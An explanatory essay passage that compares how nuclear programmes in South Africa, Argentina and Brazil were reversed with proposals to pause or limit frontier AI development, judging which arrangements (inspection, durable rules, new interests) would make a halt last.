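The military governments of Argentina and Brazil, regional rivals, had both developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection. Argentina announced its plant in November 1983, weeks before an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office. Brazil's generals handed power to a civilian, José Sarney, in 1985.

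Presidents Alfonsín of Argentina and Sarney of Brazil began opening their nuclear programmes to each other before any treaty required it. They issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy in November 1985, and in July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to see the Argentine plant at Pilcaniyeu. Sarney told Alfonsín that Brazil was about to announce its own success in enriching uranium, and in 1988 invited him to the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre.

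Their successors made the arrangement binding. In September 1990 Brazil's next president, Fernando Collor, publicly threw lime into a deep shaft that the air force had dug, apparently for a nuclear test. In July 1991 he and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. A further agreement that December added IAEA inspections. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

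Neither country had to give up enrichment. Brazil still enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 it refused to give IAEA inspectors a full view of its centrifuges, and the two sides negotiated a compromise. But the arrangement has survived more than three decades of changing governments.

Civilian rule only partly explains the outcome in Argentina and Brazil. Their military governments had settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Historians also doubt that either country had ever firmly decided to build a bomb.

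### Competing explanations

The usual explanation is that states want nuclear weapons when they feel threatened and give them up when the threat passes. This fits South Africa well but does not explain enough of the other cases. Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, pointed out that the dangers facing several countries had hardly changed in thirty years, while their nuclear policies had. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, renounced nuclear weapons while still facing much stronger enemies.

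Outside pressure can also work. Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that the United States kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons partly by threatening to abandon it militarily. Diplomatic pressure made South Africa abandon its test site in 1977. But Stumpf thought the United States went too far when it withheld fuel for two South African reactors already under inspection. In his view, this had probably pushed the country towards the bomb and lost Washington what little influence it still had. As a former official of the programme, he had some reason to blame foreigners, though the fuel dispute was real.

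Who leads the government also matters. P. W. Botha, who had confirmed the weapons programme in 1985, was still president when Cuba agreed to leave Angola. He stayed in office for eight more months without ending the programme, and de Klerk moved to end it within weeks of taking over. This suggests that the change of leader mattered, but the evidence is weak because Botha had a stroke in January 1989. In *Theory of Nuclear Reversal*, a chapter of a 2020 book, Rupal Mehta combines this explanation with the previous one. She argues that governments give up nuclear programmes in return for rewards and under threat of punishment, with military force as a further possibility, and that a change of leader can affect whether such offers work.

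Solingen argues that leaders who want to stay in power by attracting trade and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons because the weapons bring sanctions, cost money and damage a country's reputation. She adds in *Author's Response* that leaders who rely on self-sufficiency, the military and nationalism are harmed less by these consequences. De Klerk's wish to end South Africa's isolation fits her argument. So do Menem and Collor, who opened their economies and created the joint inspectorate. Alfonsín and Sarney fit less well, since they began the visits without being committed free-traders.

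### How researchers count the cases

In *Never Say Never Again*, one of the best-known comparisons, the former Israeli nuclear official Ariel Levite finds that a surprisingly large number of countries started towards nuclear weapons and then turned back. He mainly credits the United States with creating a political climate that discouraged other countries from acquiring them. He also describes "nuclear hedging", in which a state keeps the ability to build a bomb without deciding to do so. A hedging state hasn't really ended its programme, and Levite warns that some of these countries might return to weapons development.

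The number of reversals depends on which countries are counted as having wanted a bomb. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argued that intelligence estimates were often alarmist and treated other kinds of nuclear work as evidence of a weapons programme. Suppose researchers list 30 countries as having sought nuclear weapons, of which ten built them. Two-thirds then appear to have turned back. If ten of those 20 never wanted a bomb, the share drops to half.

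Even after a country has admitted to a weapons programme, it can be hard to establish when the programme began. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, American intelligence dated the start of South Africa's programme to 1973, de Klerk to 1974 and Stumpf to about 1977. The choice of date affects any test of whether the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola in 1975 caused the programme.

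There are also too few cases to separate the causes. In South Africa, the threat receded, the leader changed, and the government sought both economic recovery and a deal with the ANC, all within about two years. Four causes that may each be present or absent make 16 possible combinations, only some of which have occurred. Statistical studies can use every country and year, but they rely on the same uncertain judgements about who was seeking a bomb. In one such study, Mattiacci and Jones found that countries with the technical ability to make nuclear weapons are more likely to pursue and acquire them. If so, leaving that ability in place makes a lasting end less likely.

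### What makes an end last

In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) judge irreversibility by how costly and difficult it would be to start again. A state that still has the material, industry and knowledge can always rearm, so they prefer to call it "unarmed" instead of "disarmed". They also separate irreversibility from verification, because inspections can discourage a restart but cannot physically prevent one.

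The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how easily a new government can undo a deal that keeps equipment intact. The agreement left many of Iran's centrifuges in storage. President Trump, who had campaigned against it, withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the agreed limits a year later, and by 2023 it could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about two weeks.

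A change in the threats a country faces can weaken even an old commitment. Sweden ended its nuclear weapons research around 1970, but in April 2026 Swedish and French officials met in a new joint group on nuclear deterrence, according to PIR Center. Sweden isn't building a bomb, and it says it won't accept nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime.

Five things can make a restart harder or less attractive: destroyed equipment, dispersed staff, outside inspection, a rule that one government cannot easily cancel, and people who gain from the programme's absence. The table gives a rough judgement of each for two historical cases and the main proposals for AI.

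| Case or proposal | Equipment destroyed | Staff dispersed | Outside inspection | Durable rule | New interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Mostly, but not the uranium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Argentina and Brazil | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| One developer's voluntary pause | No | No | Partly, at Anthropic | No | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
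| US–China cap on new data centres | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| MIRI draft agreement | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Replacing training chips with inference-only chips | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Moving researchers to safety work | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |

The conditions are not equally important. Argentina and Brazil destroyed almost nothing, yet their arrangement has lasted about as long as South Africa's. Mutual inspection and a joint institution seem to have made up for the equipment the two countries kept, though neither had a pressing reason to build a bomb.

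A voluntary pause is the least likely to last, as Anthropic's dropped pledge suggests. The Sanders–Casar bill would at least create a department whose staff had reason to defend it, but a later Congress could abolish the department, much as Angela Merkel's coalition reversed Germany's first nuclear phase-out. On paper, the MIRI draft is the most likely to last because it sets strict conditions for leaving, but a government willing to break the agreement could ignore them.

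A policy can give people a new interest in keeping limits on AI or in removing them. Under a cap on new data centres, owners of existing ones could charge more and would lobby to keep the cap. Sanders's proposed AI wealth fund would give every American a payment that depends on the industry's profits, and so a reason to oppose limits on it.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

South Africa's government owned the bomb factory, employed the staff and funded the work, so de Klerk could end the programme with a written instruction. An American president has no such power over a private AI company, whose owners could go to court or support the president's opponents. Stumpf's view that a lasting reversal needs a political decision by a country's leader probably still applies, but in the United States, Congress would also have to agree.

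Secrecy also made de Klerk's task easier. Voters didn't know the weapons existed, so nobody campaigned to keep them. AI companies have hundreds of millions of users, and a halt would meet organised opposition from the first day.

The inspectors' experience with records applies more directly to AI. In South Africa, the IAEA team recommended keeping the archives for three more months, in case questions came up, and then destroying them. An AI developer that hurriedly deleted its code and training logs would make a restart harder, but it would also destroy the evidence of what it had trained.

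The biggest difference is that AI development brings in large revenues. South Africa's weapons earned nothing and, by Stumpf's figures, cost about $200 million over ten years, roughly one day of Anthropic's revenue. Solingen's economic argument may therefore work against a halt. Wanting foreign investment gave a government a reason to give up nuclear weapons, but the same aim now gives it a reason to welcome AI developers. The incentive would favour a halt only if other countries made trade conditional on halting, as the MIRI draft would by denying chips to states outside the agreement.

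Uranium was also easier to control than AI. Nobody can copy it, and physics fixes how much a given bomb design needs. Inspectors can count AI chips much as they measure uranium, but model weights are easy to copy, and any limit on chips would have to tighten as training methods improve.

Some nuclear programmes had civilian uses, as AI programmes do. South Africa's weapons plant also made fuel for a research reactor, and Argentina and Brazil kept uranium enrichment for civilian purposes. But inspectors could usually tell civilian from military use by how highly a plant enriched its uranium, and AI has no comparable measure.

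Solingen limited her argument to countries that were undecided about nuclear weapons, and excluded the great powers. None of the five nuclear states recognised by the NPT has given up its arsenal. The United States did end its biological weapons programme, but its officials considered those weapons unreliable. In AI, the two countries that matter most are great powers that value the technology highly, so a change of government in either is less likely to lead to a renunciation like South Africa's.

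The American and Chinese presidents could begin as Argentina and Brazil did, by each inviting the other's experts to a large data centre before agreeing on any limit. Brazil's President Sarney visited Argentina's uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu four years before the two countries created their joint nuclear inspectorate.
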